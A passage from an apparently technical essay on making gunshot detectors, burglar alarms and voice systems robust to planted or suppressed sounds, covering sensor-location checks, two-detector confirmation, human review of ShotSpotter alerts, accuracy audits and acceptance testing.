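But an attacker who knows both models can choose a change that works on both. The smallest such change is about (0.224, −0.032), with a length of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for either model alone. If several models are equally sensitive but respond to entirely different changes, the length needed grows with the square root of their number, so a change that works on four models need be only 6 dB louder than one that works on a single model. Real neural networks are not this simple, but the example shows why models that make independent errors in ordinary use can still fail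 together under attack.

A proper test of voting needs an attacker who optimises against all the models at once. Even if voting withstands that attack, it offers little protection against playback, since a realistic recording of a gunshot should trigger every model.

### Checking where the sound came from

Several microphones in different places can test something that a single recording can't show. Besides comparing arrival times, the system can compare loudness, because sound gets fainter along the way. In open air, a small source loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles:

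$$L(r)=L_1-20\log_{10} r ,$$

where $L_1$ is the level one metre from the source and $r$ is the distance in metres.

Muzzle blasts typically reach 120 to 160 dB. Suppose an attacker places a loudspeaker one metre from sensor A, where it produces 100 dB. A 150 dB gunshot 316 metres away would also reach sensor A at 100 dB, since 20 log₁₀ 316 is about 50. Sensor B is 100 metres beyond sensor A in the same direction.

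| | Loudspeaker | Gunshot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to sensor A | 1 m | 316 m |
| Level at sensor A | 100 dB | 100 dB |
| Distance to sensor B | 101 m | 416 m |
| Level at sensor B | 60 dB | 98 dB |
| Delay between A and B | 0.29 s | 0.29 s |

The loudspeaker can be identified here by how much its sound fades between the two sensors, since it loses 40 dB and the gunshot loses about 2 dB. The delay is the same for both sounds because they travel the same extra 100 metres. Turning up the volume doesn't help the attacker, because it raises the readings at both sensors equally.

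If one sensor is off to the side, the delay between sensors can also help distinguish the loudspeaker from the gunshot. If sensor C is 100 metres to the side of A, the loudspeaker's sound reaches C about 0.29 seconds after A, compared with only 0.05 seconds for the gunshot. In a home, the delay between two microphones could similarly show whether the sound of breaking glass came from the window or the television.

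The number of sensors that detect a sound limits how much the system can check. The system must estimate the source's two map coordinates, the time of the sound and its loudness. Each sensor supplies one arrival time and one level, so three sensors give six measurements for four unknowns, leaving only two to check the fit. On an even grid with ShotSpotter's published densities of 2 to 12 sensors per square kilometre, neighbouring sensors would be about 290 to 710 metres apart, so a weak shot might reach too few of them for a good check.

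Echoes also make real gunshots look inconsistent. If a building blocks the direct path and a sensor picks up a reflection that travelled 50 metres further, the sound arrives about 0.15 seconds late and is fainter. The system has to tolerate such errors, so an attacker's imitation doesn't have to be exact. Someone with a synchronised loudspeaker near each sensor could in principle imitate the right delays and levels, though they would first have to find the sensors. Setting off a firecracker is much simpler and would also pass the location check.

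If a strict check discards any event with one implausible reading, an attacker can suppress detection of a real gunshot by making noise beside one sensor. A safer design discards only the implausible reading and tries to locate the source with the others, but this works only when enough sensors remain.

### Flash, vibration, cameras and calls

Some gunshot detectors combine a microphone with an infrared sensor, because a gun produces a flash as well as a bang. Indoors, checking for both helps the detector reject a slammed door, which can sound like a shot but makes no flash, and a glint of sunlight, which is silent. Sound takes about 29 milliseconds to cross 10 metres and light takes almost no time, so the detector can also check whether the delay between flash and bang fits a source inside the room.

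Requiring both signals makes forced triggers harder, but the infrared sensor needs a line of sight to the flash or to a surface that reflects it. A shot from behind a pillar might produce no alert. Flash suppressors, which break up the burning gas at the muzzle, also weaken the infrared signal. A firecracker can produce both a flash and a bang, so the simplest attack can trigger both sensors.

The physical argument for this design is sound, but a vendor's demonstration with live gunfire tests only whether the system detects real shots. A buyer should ask an independent tester to try firecrackers, recordings played alongside a flashing lamp, and shots outside the infrared sensor's view, and to report the results for each sensor separately. The evidence considered here includes no such independent test.

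A vibration sensor attached to a window can detect the pane breaking even when white noise masks the sound, so an alarm that either signal can trigger is harder to suppress. In a factory, though, a hammer blow on a machine's casing reaches both the microphone and the vibration sensor, so their agreement is weak evidence of a fault. A temperature reading from the bearing would be better evidence.

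Feeding data from all the sensors into one neural network can also lose the benefit of having several sensors. If the network in effect averages a sound score and a flash score and raises an alert above 0.45, a sound score of 1 triggers the alert even when the flash score is 0, because the average is 0.5. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists the fragility of this kind of fusion among the overlooked safety problems of robots and other machines that sense their surroundings. Keeping the sensors' decisions separate and combining them by a fixed rule at least lets a tester see which sensor failed.

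Cameras and emergency calls can support a gunshot alert, but requiring them would suppress many real alerts. In a letter disputing an audit by New York City's comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police report that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in the city bring no emergency call. If so, a system that required a call would act on at most a quarter of shootings. The company also cites a study in St. Louis County, Missouri, in which police received alerts about four times as many gunshot incidents in areas with ShotSpotter as in comparable areas without it.

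Both figures support SoundThinking's case, but the company doesn't explain how anyone counted the unreported shootings. If the police counted alerts that had no matching call, false alerts would inflate the total. The letter's explanation of why other evidence is often missing is more convincing. Revolvers don't eject their casings, a shooter in a car may drive away with the casings, and cameras may not cover the spot.

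A call to the police isn't always independent evidence either. A firecracker can fool both the microphone and the neighbour who calls, and a hoaxer can call when there was no bang.

### Two signals before the police come

Burglar alarms have used these rules for decades, though mostly with motion and door sensors rather than audio classifiers. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that between 94% and 99% of American police responses to alarms are to false activations. Police in several countries have therefore asked for confirmation before they send anyone.

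The British approach uses a second detector. 4NI's *RUC change policy to ensure fewer false alarms* reported at the time that every alarm system installed in Northern Ireland from October 2001 needed a second sensor activation before the police would respond. Under the 2010 British standard, as described in *Appendix 4* of a manufacturer's manual, two independent detectors must report within a confirmation time, which the installer sets to between 30 and 60 minutes. They can cover the same area only if they use different technologies.

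A practical test of independence is whether a single cause could falsely trigger both sensors. An insect crawling over one motion detector shouldn't set off another in a different room, and a draught that disturbs a motion detector shouldn't set off a glass-break microphone. Two glass-break microphones in one room would fail the test, because the same recording could trigger both.

The rule can reduce both errors because it accepts any two detectors. Suppose a house has five, each with one random false activation a month. After one fires, the chance that any of the other four fires within an hour is about 4 in 720, or 0.6%. If a burglar passes all five and each has a 20% chance of missing him, the chance that fewer than two fire is only 0.7%. But a dog that wanders from room to room or an owner who forgets the code can also trigger two detectors, and a burglar who takes something from just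 inside the window may trigger only one.

BSI's *Design, installation and configuration of intruder and hold-up alarm systems* (2021) has since made the two-detector method optional, with separate clauses for confirmation by sound and by video. A gunshot network is supposed to send an alert within a minute, so it couldn't wait half an hour for a second signal in any case.

Many North American cities instead adopted verified response, in which a guard, the owner or a camera must confirm a break-in before the police respond. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* notes that such policies exempt hold-up, duress and panic alarms. Someone facing an armed robber can't wait for a guard to check, so the police accept more false calls to avoid missing a real one. Cities can charge for the false calls.

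Listening to the premises through a microphone proved a weak way to confirm an alarm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives false-alarm rates for these audio calls of 80% in London, 82% in Salt Lake City, 92% in Burien, Washington, and 96% in Fremont, California. Salt Lake City's rate was still a large improvement, since 18 in 100 audio calls were genuine compared with one in 100 for its alarms in general, though the number of audio calls was small.

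### What happened to false dispatches

Salt Lake City introduced verified response in December 2000. Police responses to alarms fell 90%, from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001. To allow for other changes, Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted combination of similar cities that hadn't adopted the policy. They associate the policy with an 87% annual reduction in alarm responses and a 26% reduction in burglaries, but don't claim that it caused either.

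The raw figures support that caution. Recorded burglaries rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002 before falling in later years, and the city introduced steeper fines along with the new rule. Valid alarm responses also fell, from 64 in 2000 to 5 in 2001, so the drop in dispatches alone doesn't show that the policy removed only false ones. The police didn't necessarily miss 59 burglaries, since most of the remaining responses were to panic, robbery and duress alarms, and burglaries that guards had confirmed may have appeared elsewhere in the records.

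Results elsewhere varied widely. Among eight cities that could supply data, false alarms fell by 97% in Milwaukee over two years but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado. Broomfield rarely fined anyone and let officers answer unverified alarms when they had time, so its rule changed little in practice.

Cheaper measures also cut false calls. Requiring alarm companies to try two phone numbers before calling the police reduced false calls by about 25% to 40%, according to the Center. Montgomery County, Maryland, and Seattle each reduced them by about 60% with registration, better screening by alarm companies and fines, according to the US Office of Justice Programs. The underlying study had no control groups, as Governing points out, so it can't show how much each measure contributed.

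Seattle went further in October 2024, when its *Alarm System Monitoring* rules began requiring supporting evidence, such as audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness. Of 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, an industry campaign page, asks residents whether they want to risk being in that 4%. The objection is fair for burglaries that trip only a motion sensor, and 4% of 13,000 is up to 520 calls a year. Accepting audio as evidence also gives attackers a reason to play a recording, since the same recording might both trigger the alarm and confirm it.

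In Britain, false alarm calls fell by 268,376, or 30%, in 2002, the largest annual drop on record at the time. Police credited their new policy and confirmed alarms, according to IFSEC Insider's *ACPO delighted by new drop in false alarm calls*. But calls had also fallen in each of the previous nine years, and Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, shows a 12.2% drop in 1996–97, before the two-signal requirement.

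Genuine calls also fell by 28% in 2002, to 69,927. By these figures, about one call in ten was genuine both before and after the change. If confirmation had mainly filtered out false calls, that share should have risen. Genuine calls could have fallen because there were fewer burglaries or because some real break-ins set off only one detector.

NSI's *Police and security industry collaboration helping to reduce false alarm calls* (2017) gives 120,000 false calls in 2016, down from 1.5 million or more a generation earlier. NSI inspects and certifies security companies, and its figure came from a police crime-prevention body. These totals don't separate the effect of second detectors from the effects of better equipment or of police no longer answering some alarms.

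### Turning false alarms into silence

The British policy can also help a patient attacker. Under the edition in *Police Requirements & Response to Security Systems* (Watson, 2017), police stop responding to a system after three false calls in twelve months. To regain a police response, an older system must add confirmation. A system that already has it must either be repaired and go 90 days without a false call or add another method of confirmation. Devon & Cornwall Police quote the three-call rule under the policy's newer title.

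A burglar who can force three alerts could therefore get the police to ignore the fourth. In Watson's edition, a call that results from a criminal attack on the alarm doesn't count as false, but an activation without visible damage or entry does unless someone proves otherwise. Sound played through a closed window leaves no damage, so an alert it triggers would count as false by default. The 2025 edition revised the definitions of false alarms, according to NSI's *NPCC Releases 2025 Policy Update for Police Response to Security Systems*, so an owner should check the current wording.

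Requiring a second detector makes those three forced alerts harder to produce, as long as the same sound can't trigger both. The owner should also keep the audio from every activation, including those that never reached the police. If the recordings from three different nights contain the sound of the same pane breaking, that would be good evidence of an attack.

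## Putting a person between the alert and the action

A gunshot network can't wait half an hour for a second detector, so ShotSpotter has an employee listen to each suspected gunshot before the police receive an alert. Similarly, a bank can pass doubtful calls to a clerk, and an alarm company can have an operator play back the audio.

### What a reviewer can and cannot hear

People are good at catching computed perturbations because they don't hear what the classifier responds to. If an attacker perturbs a clip of street noise until the classifier labels it "gunshot", a reviewer still hears street noise and rejects the alert. In the listening tests described earlier, some people noticed that altered music or speech sounded odd, but nobody heard the words the attacker had hidden.

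A good imitation can fool a person as easily as a model, as the university hoax calls and the cloned chief financial officer showed. Human review therefore helps least against the easiest attacks and most against the one that takes the most skill.

A human reviewer can't recover suppressed events, because the reviewer hears only what the classifier passes on. If the classifier passes on a share $d$ of real events and the reviewer accepts a share $a$ of those, the system reports a share $d\times a$ of real events, which is never more than $d$. In the earlier example, the network reported 900 of a city's 1,000 shootings, along with 100 other bangs. A reviewer who accepts 98% of the real shots and 20% of the other bangs would leave 882 correct alerts and 20 false ones. That would remove 80 false alerts but raise the number of missed shootings from 100 to 118.

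A reviewer can help indirectly by making it practical to lower the classifier's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold sends the reviewer 960 of the shootings and 2,000 other bangs. The same reviewer would then approve 941 correct alerts and 400 false ones. An attacker would also have to lower a gunshot's score further to hide it. But the reviewer would have three times as many clips to check, and many more false alerts would get through.

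### Listening to what the classifier discarded

To find suppressed events, someone has to listen to sounds that raised no alert. If the operator picks 1% of these sounds at random, the reviewer will hear, on average, 1% of the missed events. For example, if a classifier discards a million sounds a year and 100 of them are shootings, the reviewer will listen to 10,000 clips and find one shooting on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

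If attackers suppressed another 50 shootings, the expected number in the sample would rise only to 1.5, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Even if the reviewer finds nothing in 10,000 clips, there could still be about 300 shootings among the million. Random review will rarely expose a particular attack, but it puts a rough upper limit on the number of misses, which reviewing alerts can't do.

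Reviewers can find more missed shootings by listening to the discarded sounds that scored just below the threshold than by listening to a random sample. If half of the missed shootings are among the 10,000 sounds closest to the threshold, reviewing those finds 50 shootings instead of one for the same effort. But a deliberate attack may push the score far below the threshold, so the operator should keep a random sample as well. Someone should also check the stored audio whenever a caller or a hospital reports a shooting that triggered no alert.

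ShotSpotter's sensors keep that audio for only 30 hours, so someone could check it after a hospital's report the next morning but not after a lawyer's request months later. Keeping more audio would add to the privacy risks of street microphones. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch already objects to those risks, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*.

The operator also needs to record whether a person or the system rejected each missed event. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, from Duke's Wilson Center, attributes eight missed incidents to "human or system error". Human and system errors need different remedies, because retraining the classifier won't help if a reviewer threw out the alert.

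### Deciding within a minute

ShotSpotter installed its first sensors in 1996 and for years relied on local dispatchers and police to review the alerts. It added its own reviewers in 2011. They listen to every potential gunshot the sensors detect and can confirm or change the software's label, according to Associated Press' *4 Takeaways* (2021). The company aims to complete the whole process in under a minute, so the reviewer has less time than that.

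A court case in Chicago made the reviewers' confidential instructions public. Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* describes the 19-page document by David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the review centres. Reviewers consider whether the sounds have the cadence of gunfire, whether the picture of the audio looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they feel "100% certainty", but compelling audio can override everything else.

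Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, read the document for the Associated Press. He said some recordings are obviously gunshots, but others are just a series of pings and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

The New York police had asked the company not to send alerts labelled "probable gunfire", and the document tells reviewers to be decisive. Experts told the Associated Press that such guidance, combined with time pressure, could lead reviewers to classify doubtful sounds as gunfire. It could also lead reviewers to reject many real shots if they took "100% certainty" literally. Only a test with known sounds could show which error is more common.

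SoundThinking likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know firearms, and musicians, who may have better hearing. Training includes hundreds of recordings and visits to rifle ranges. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) is less flattering. It describes two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring and job advertisements that ask for a year's work experience, preferably in a call centre. Neither account gives an error rate for reviewers.

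Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the classifier. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, has said that human feedback improves its classifications. If a reviewer accepts a firecracker as a gunshot and the company trains on that label, the classifier may become more likely to mistake firecrackers for gunshots.

### Who makes the decision

The company told the Associated Press in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. But according to a letter to Chicago council members that Max cites, reviewers rejected 94% of the sounds the software labelled as gunfire in the city over 11 months of that year (648,332 of 691,392).

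Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. If 648,332 rejections were 10% of the reviewers' decisions, the reviewers would have had to judge about 6.5 million Chicago sounds in 11 months, or one every four or five seconds. The company didn't answer when the Associated Press later asked whether the 10% figure was still accurate.

Reviewers who overrule the software 10% of the time are checking a classifier that is usually right, but if they reject 94% of its gunfire labels, the software is only a coarse filter and the reviewers make the real decision. At that rate, they would have had to reject about 2,070 gunfire labels a day in Chicago alone, or one every 42 seconds on average.

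Max concludes that either the software is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are spoiling accurate results. A third possibility is that the company deliberately set a low threshold to avoid missing gunshots. That can be a sensible design, but it makes the reviewers' errors very important. If 1% of the sounds they rejected were gunfire, they discarded nearly 6,500 real incidents while accepting 43,060 sounds.

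### The firecracker that became a gunshot

In 2020, Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murdering a man in a car, based partly on ShotSpotter data. Evidence at pretrial hearings showed that the software had classified the noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence. A reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Max adds that ShotSpotter gave two location estimates more than a mile apart. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

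The reviewer may still have been right, since someone had shot the victim and the microphones may have picked up that shot. The 98% is also the software's own score, and it can be read as the chance of being right only if someone has checked it against known sounds. The failure was letting one person's quick judgment settle such a strong disagreement and then using the result in a murder case.

A label can be reliable enough to send a patrol car but not to support a prosecution. Responding to a possible gunshot may be reasonable even when the label is doubtful, because ignoring it could leave a wounded person without help. A prosecution leaves time for a slower examination by people with known error rates. When the public defender's office subpoenaed the company's guidelines and scientific protocols, it received only the 19-page document.

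In its reply to the Associated Press, the company called human review a positive check on the algorithm. Tom Chittum, one of its vice presidents, said data from millions of incidents proved that review adds accuracy and consistency. He also cited a 97% accuracy rate, verified by an analytics firm the company had commissioned.

### How the 97% figure is built

Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) gives an accuracy of 97.63% across 270,367 alerts in 2022, and a false-alert rate of 0.36%. The error count starts with police departments' reports of possible errors. SoundThinking investigates each report and decides whether there was a false alert, a missed shot, a real shot that it detected but didn't report, or a location more than 25 metres off. Edgeworth then checks SoundThinking's records and repeats the calculations.

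An alert that nobody questions counts as correct. If police report a share $r$ of the false alerts and the company accepts all of those reports, the true false-alert rate is

$$\frac{0.36\%}{r}.$$

If police report one in 20 false alerts, the true rate is 7.2%, and if they report one in 100, it is 36%. Missed shots are also undercounted, because police can't report gunfire that nobody told them about.

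Edgeworth tested whether departments that rarely report errors had inflated the result. Leaving them out, or assuming that they had many more errors, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A few such departments therefore don't distort the average, but the test doesn't show what would happen if nearly all departments reported only a small share of the errors.

This may be a problem in Chicago. Max found that a subpoena for the city's error notices from 2020 produced only 27. Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police recorded 37,274 responses to alerts in which they found no evidence of a gun crime. Many of those alerts may have been real, but the police evidently asked the company to recheck very few.

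Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that customers' error reports can't replace rigorous testing, and that SoundThinking had not reported false-positive and false-negative rates under realistic conditions. The company replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that officers would soon stop relying on a system that kept sending them on dead-end calls. Some departments did stop. Max lists Charlotte, where police found evidence of gunfire after one alert in 41, and San Antonio, where they found none after about 80% of alerts. New York, however, renewed its contract.

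New York's contract requires 90% accuracy, with financial penalties for missing that target. In its letter to the city's comptroller, SoundThinking says it has met this requirement "a majority of the time", which implies that it sometimes fell short. So the 97% average doesn't hold for every city in every month. New York may be noisier than other cities, or its police may report more of the errors.

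Max describes four kinds of evidence that a forensic method should have: the developer's own tests on known sounds, tests at each site where it operates, an independent examination of the software, and a large study of the human reviewers' errors. He finds that SoundThinking has produced only part of the first. The main example is the Pittsburgh test, which included no firecrackers and so couldn't measure false alerts. It also took place on a quiet night, in open spaces with unusually dense sensors.

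Testing for both errors is possible. Max cites trials of another gunshot detector, SECURES, in two Virginia cities, where independent testers fired guns and set off firecrackers. Max isn't a neutral critic, because he heads forensic science at the public defender's office in Williams's county. SoundThinking could answer much of his criticism by publishing the missing tests.

### What police find after an alert

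The confirmation rate is the share of alerts for which responders later find evidence of the event. Police in three cities have released enough data to calculate something like it. Every alert in the table had already passed human review.

| City and period | Alerts | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | Evidence of a gun-related crime | 9.1% |
| New York, March 2015 to August 2024 | 75,266 | Casings, bullet damage, a wounded person, video or an emergency call | 16.57% |
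| Detroit, 2021 to November 2022 | 5,853 | A recovered firearm | 13.63% |

The Chicago figures come from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The 9.1% rate is calculated as if police found nothing after the 8,346 alerts that have no recorded outcome. Excluding those alerts raises the rate to 10.9%. The city's deputy inspector general said the report was "not about technological accuracy" (quoted in EFF, 2021).

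Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' group that opposes the contract, obtained the New York police's log and calculated the 16.57% from it. The police label each unconfirmed alert "FALSE" in the log, which can mislead a reader who doesn't know how they use the word.

The Detroit study was still under peer review in June 2026, when two of its researchers, Divya Ramjee and Tian An Wong, discussed it in The Conversation (2026). Their data run from February 2018 to November 2022, but the alerts began only in 2021, when the system became active. Only two alerts led to an arrest, though the researchers don't consider arrests a good measure of the system's success. They also found no change in police response times.

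Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, objects in *ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (Detroit Free Press, 2026) that the study predates the full roll-out. The system expanded in 2023, so his objection fairly limits what the study can show about Detroit today, but it doesn't undermine the results for the first two years.

These cities' rates can't be compared directly. Bettison writes that 24.5% of Detroit's alerts in 2025 had no matching emergency call. New York counts a matching call as confirmation, so at least 75.5% of those alerts would be confirmed under its rule. New York police also recovered a gun after fewer than 0.9% of alerts, about a fifteenth of Detroit's rate. A gap that wide may be due more to how the two departments keep records than to their microphones.

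### Why unconfirmed does not mean false

A real shooting can leave nothing for the police to find. SoundThinking points out that shooters may pick up their casings because a national database can link casings to a gun, that wounded people may leave the scene, and that witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts that, it says, even an untrained listener would recognise as gunshots. These recordings are weaker evidence, because the dispute is about how reliably people can recognise gunshots by ear.

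Confirmed doesn't always mean true, either. In New York, a call from a neighbour who had heard a firecracker would confirm the alert.

If $t$ is the share of alerts that are real gunfire and $e$ is the share of real shootings that leave something the police count as confirmation, then, ignoring false confirmations, the confirmation rate is

$$c=t\times e .$$

New York's confirmation rate of 16.57% would mean that 83% of alerts are real if police can confirm a fifth of real shootings, but only 33% if they can confirm half. The rate therefore reveals little about the system's accuracy until someone measures $e$, the share of real shootings that police can confirm. A city could estimate $e$ by taking shootings already established by video and calculating what share officers would have confirmed without the video.

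SoundThinking claims that 75% to 80% of New York's shots-fired incidents bring no emergency call. If that is right and every alert were real, calls alone would confirm at least 20% of alerts. The police confirmed only 16.57% by all methods together, which implies that no more than about 83% of alerts were real. This estimate is rough, because the company's figure comes from a 2018 report and the police may not have matched every call to its alert, but it is hard to reconcile with a false-alert rate below 1%.

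Brooklyn Defender Services found that New York's alerts rise by 200% to 250% around 4 July while the confirmation rate falls. This could be because reviewers mistake fireworks for gunfire, or because people fire guns in celebration on a night when police have less time to search. The Police Foundation (2021) similarly notes that when a new system increases the number of gunshot calls, the extra calls may be previously unreported gunfire, false alerts or both.

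### How accurate listeners are

The best test of whether reviewers help would use sounds whose source is known. The Associated Press describes a 2022 study in *Forensic Science International* that compared how well people and voice-recognition software identify speakers. Every human listener did worse than the software alone. So a bank clerk who listens for the customer's voice may be a poor substitute for speaker-verification software, though a clerk can also ask questions or notice an odd request.

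That study tested voices, and people may do better with gunshots. Geoffrey Morrison, one of its researchers, said he didn't know whether ShotSpotter's software and reviewers together would outperform the software alone, and that the company should find out. A test could compare the errors of the software, the reviewers, and the two together on gunshots and firecrackers recorded by the network's own sensors, at various distances and with real echoes. The reviewers would work under their usual time limit.

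Fingerprint examiners show why confidence and experience aren't enough. According to Max, they used to testify that their method had no chance of error. A study of 169 examiners then measured how often they made mistakes and disagreed about the same prints. After such studies, examiners slowly began to make more modest claims in court.

### Rules for the reviewer

Reviewers should listen and record their own answer before they see the software's score. Max cites research in which computer-generated lists of candidates led fingerprint examiners to check some candidates less thoroughly and sometimes to make more errors. A reviewer who follows the score, much like a second model trained on the same data, is not an independent check.

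In June 2022, ShotSpotter stopped showing reviewers the software's confidence. This is an improvement, but reviewers still know that a clip reached them because the system suspected gunfire. The address and recent incidents nearby could also influence them, so these should stay hidden until the reviewer has answered. The operator can then compare the reviewer's answer with the software's and send strong disagreements, such as the one in the Williams case, to a second listener who doesn't know the first one's answer.

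A reviewer should also be allowed to answer "uncertain". Without that option, a reviewer who is barely persuaded sends the police the same message as one who is certain, and officers may arrive expecting a gunman, as they did before the Chicago fireworks shooting. Doubt can be useful information, since *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, from Duke University, reports that alerts for "probable gunfire" or only a few rounds led to less evidence and fewer identified victims.

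The operator must decide in advance what happens when the reviewer is unsure, because an attacker can try to create that uncertainty. If uncertain alerts are dropped, an attacker can suppress the response to a real gunshot by adding noise that makes it hard to recognise. If every uncertain alert brings the usual response, an attacker can trigger it with a poor imitation of a gunshot.

The time limit should depend on how much harm a delay would do. A bank can often hold a large transfer for an hour while someone calls the customer back, but a person bleeding from a gunshot wound can't wait that long. If the reviewer is still undecided about a gunshot clip when time runs out, the system should send the alert marked "uncertain" instead of making the reviewer guess. The reviewer can then keep listening, provided the operator can correct or cancel the alert.

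Staffing must also cover the busiest hour. A person who needs 20 seconds per clip can judge 180 an hour, so 1,000 clips in an hour would require six people. With too few reviewers, holiday fireworks or an attacker setting off firecrackers could fill the queue and delay the review of a real shooting.

The operator should mix test clips with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work and automatically stop those clips before they reach a dispatcher. The clips should include real gunshots, firecrackers, recordings replayed through loudspeakers and audio altered with computed perturbations. A bank would use genuine callers and new voice clones instead. Playing the same clip twice, weeks apart, shows whether a reviewer is consistent, and giving it to several reviewers shows whether they agree.

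If reviewers accept 25 of 500 firecracker clips as gunshots, their error rate on such clips is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. Their error rate on real gunshots matters just as much, because a reviewer who rejected every clip would make no errors on the firecrackers.

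## Setting the response, accepting the system and monitoring it

An alert can pass both a classifier and a reviewer and still be wrong, so the operator has to decide in advance how much to do in response to a single alert.

### When a probability justifies acting

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event is real, so that 70% of the sounds scoring 0.7 are gunfire. Write $p$ for this probability, $C_F$ for the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ for the cost of a miss. Acting on an alert costs $(1-p)C_F$ on average, and ignoring it costs $pC_M$. Acting is cheaper when

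$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If missing a shooting is nine times as bad as sending a patrol car for nothing, the police should send the car whenever the probability of a shooting is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If breaking down the wrong door is as bad as failing to break down the right one, they need a probability above 50%. The same alert can therefore justify sending a car but not breaking down a door. Even rough estimates of harm show which actions need stronger evidence, although nobody can measure exactly how bad a death or a wrongful shooting is.

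The rule fails when someone chooses the sounds, because the score no longer measures how likely the event is. Suppose 100 sounds a year score about 0.9 and 90 of them are gunfire. If an attacker finds a recording that also scores 0.9 and plays it 100 times, only 90 of the 200 sounds with that score are gunfire, so a score of 0.9 now means a probability of 45%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A burglar can do the reverse with noise that lowers the score for breaking glass to 0.02, so a low score no longer means that a break-in is unlikely. The operator can't fix this with a standard correction, because the attacker decides how many sounds to plant, and where.

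### How planted sounds change the odds

Even an accurate classifier raises many false alerts when the event is rare. Suppose a city's network picks up 10,000 loud bangs in a year and 100 of them are gunfire. If the classifier detects 95% of the gunfire and mistakes 1% of the other bangs for gunfire, it raises 95 true alerts and 99 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 95/194, or 49%.

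Suppose someone plants 50 extra sounds and the network accepts 80% of them. That adds 40 false alerts and lowers precision to 95/234, or 41%. The planted sounds are 0.5% of all bangs but cause 29% of the false alerts.

| Year | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 50 planted sounds | 95 | 139 | 41% |
| Attackers hide 20 of the 100 shootings | 76 | 99 | 43% |
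| Ten times as many bangs, same gunfire | 95 | 999 | 9% |

Hiding 20 shootings lowers precision about as much as planting 50 sounds, so a fall in precision doesn't show which attack is under way. The total number of alerts is a better indicator because planted sounds raise it and hidden shootings lower it. Fireworks can reduce precision more than either attack. In the last row, precision falls below the 10% that justified sending a car.

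An attacker can create the same conditions on one street. If a block normally produces two true and two false alerts a year, 17 more false ones lower the precision of its alerts to 2/21, just under 10%. Police who applied the cost rule mechanically would stop answering alerts from that block, which may be what the attacker wanted. A run of false alerts from one place is a reason to investigate, as with the British alarms that lose their police response after three false calls.

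### Matching the response to the evidence

Since an attacker can manipulate the classifier's score, the operator should limit which actions a sound can trigger by itself. A sound alone can trigger reversible steps, but irreversible ones should wait for evidence that the same sound could not have produced. A second microphone is not enough because it could pick up the same sound. The divisions below apply this principle and are not an established standard.

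| System | On the sound alone | Only with independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot sensors | Save the audio, send a patrol car, look for wounded people | Force, a search of a home, an arrest |
| Glass-break detector | Sound the siren, message the owner, switch on lights | Treating someone at the address as a burglar |
| Voice login | Read out a balance | A large transfer, a new payee, a change of registered phone |
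| Fake-speech detector | Ask for a second factor, pass the call to a clerk | Closing the account, accusing the caller of fraud |
| Industrial sound monitor | Slow or stop the machine, if stopping is safe | Restarting it, scrapping an expensive part |

An attacker who can only make sounds can then trigger nothing beyond the responses in the middle column, but those can still cause harm. Sending a patrol car is reversible only if nothing happens when it arrives, as the Chicago fireworks shooting showed. The dispatcher should therefore tell officers that they are going to an unconfirmed sound, and their training should make clear that such a sound is not evidence that the first person they meet is armed. Waiting for proof before sending anyone would be worse for a wounded person.

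A reversible action can also be all the attacker needs. A saboteur may only want to stop a production line. The factory can have an engineer check the machine with a vibration or temperature sensor, so that a false stop lasts minutes instead of a whole shift. A thief may want to send every patrol car to the other side of town, and police can limit this problem by keeping some cars in reserve.

### Testing the whole chain before accepting it

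An acceptance test is the buyer's last chance to refuse the system. It should run from a sound at the microphone to the message on a responder's screen. If a perturbed clip fools the classifier but the reviewer rejects it, it does not count as a forced trigger. A gunshot that the reviewer rejects counts as a miss, even if the classifier detected it.

The first check is whether the sensors are in the right places, which can be done with a map and without test gunfire. Roanoke, Virginia, removed its Flock Raven gunshot detectors within months of approving them. Crews had installed 41, 30 of them in the wrong locations. Tuccille, in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, quotes a local report that blamed mistyped addresses, such as "Grange Ave." for "Orange Ave.", and a location list the council had never approved. The city first reported 16 misplaced sensors and corrected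 the figure a day later.

The buyer and the vendor should then agree in writing on the pass criteria before any counted trial. Otherwise the vendor can explain away each failure. Forced triggers and suppression need separate criteria, because a detector that never responds would score perfectly on forced triggers. The table gives an example for a glass-break alarm with a human reviewer. Each result in the last column is the minimum that supports its criterion with 95% confidence.

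| Measure | Criterion | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with no attack | At least 90% | 133 of 140 real breaks |
| Detection under each suppression attack | At least 80% | 121 of 140 real breaks |
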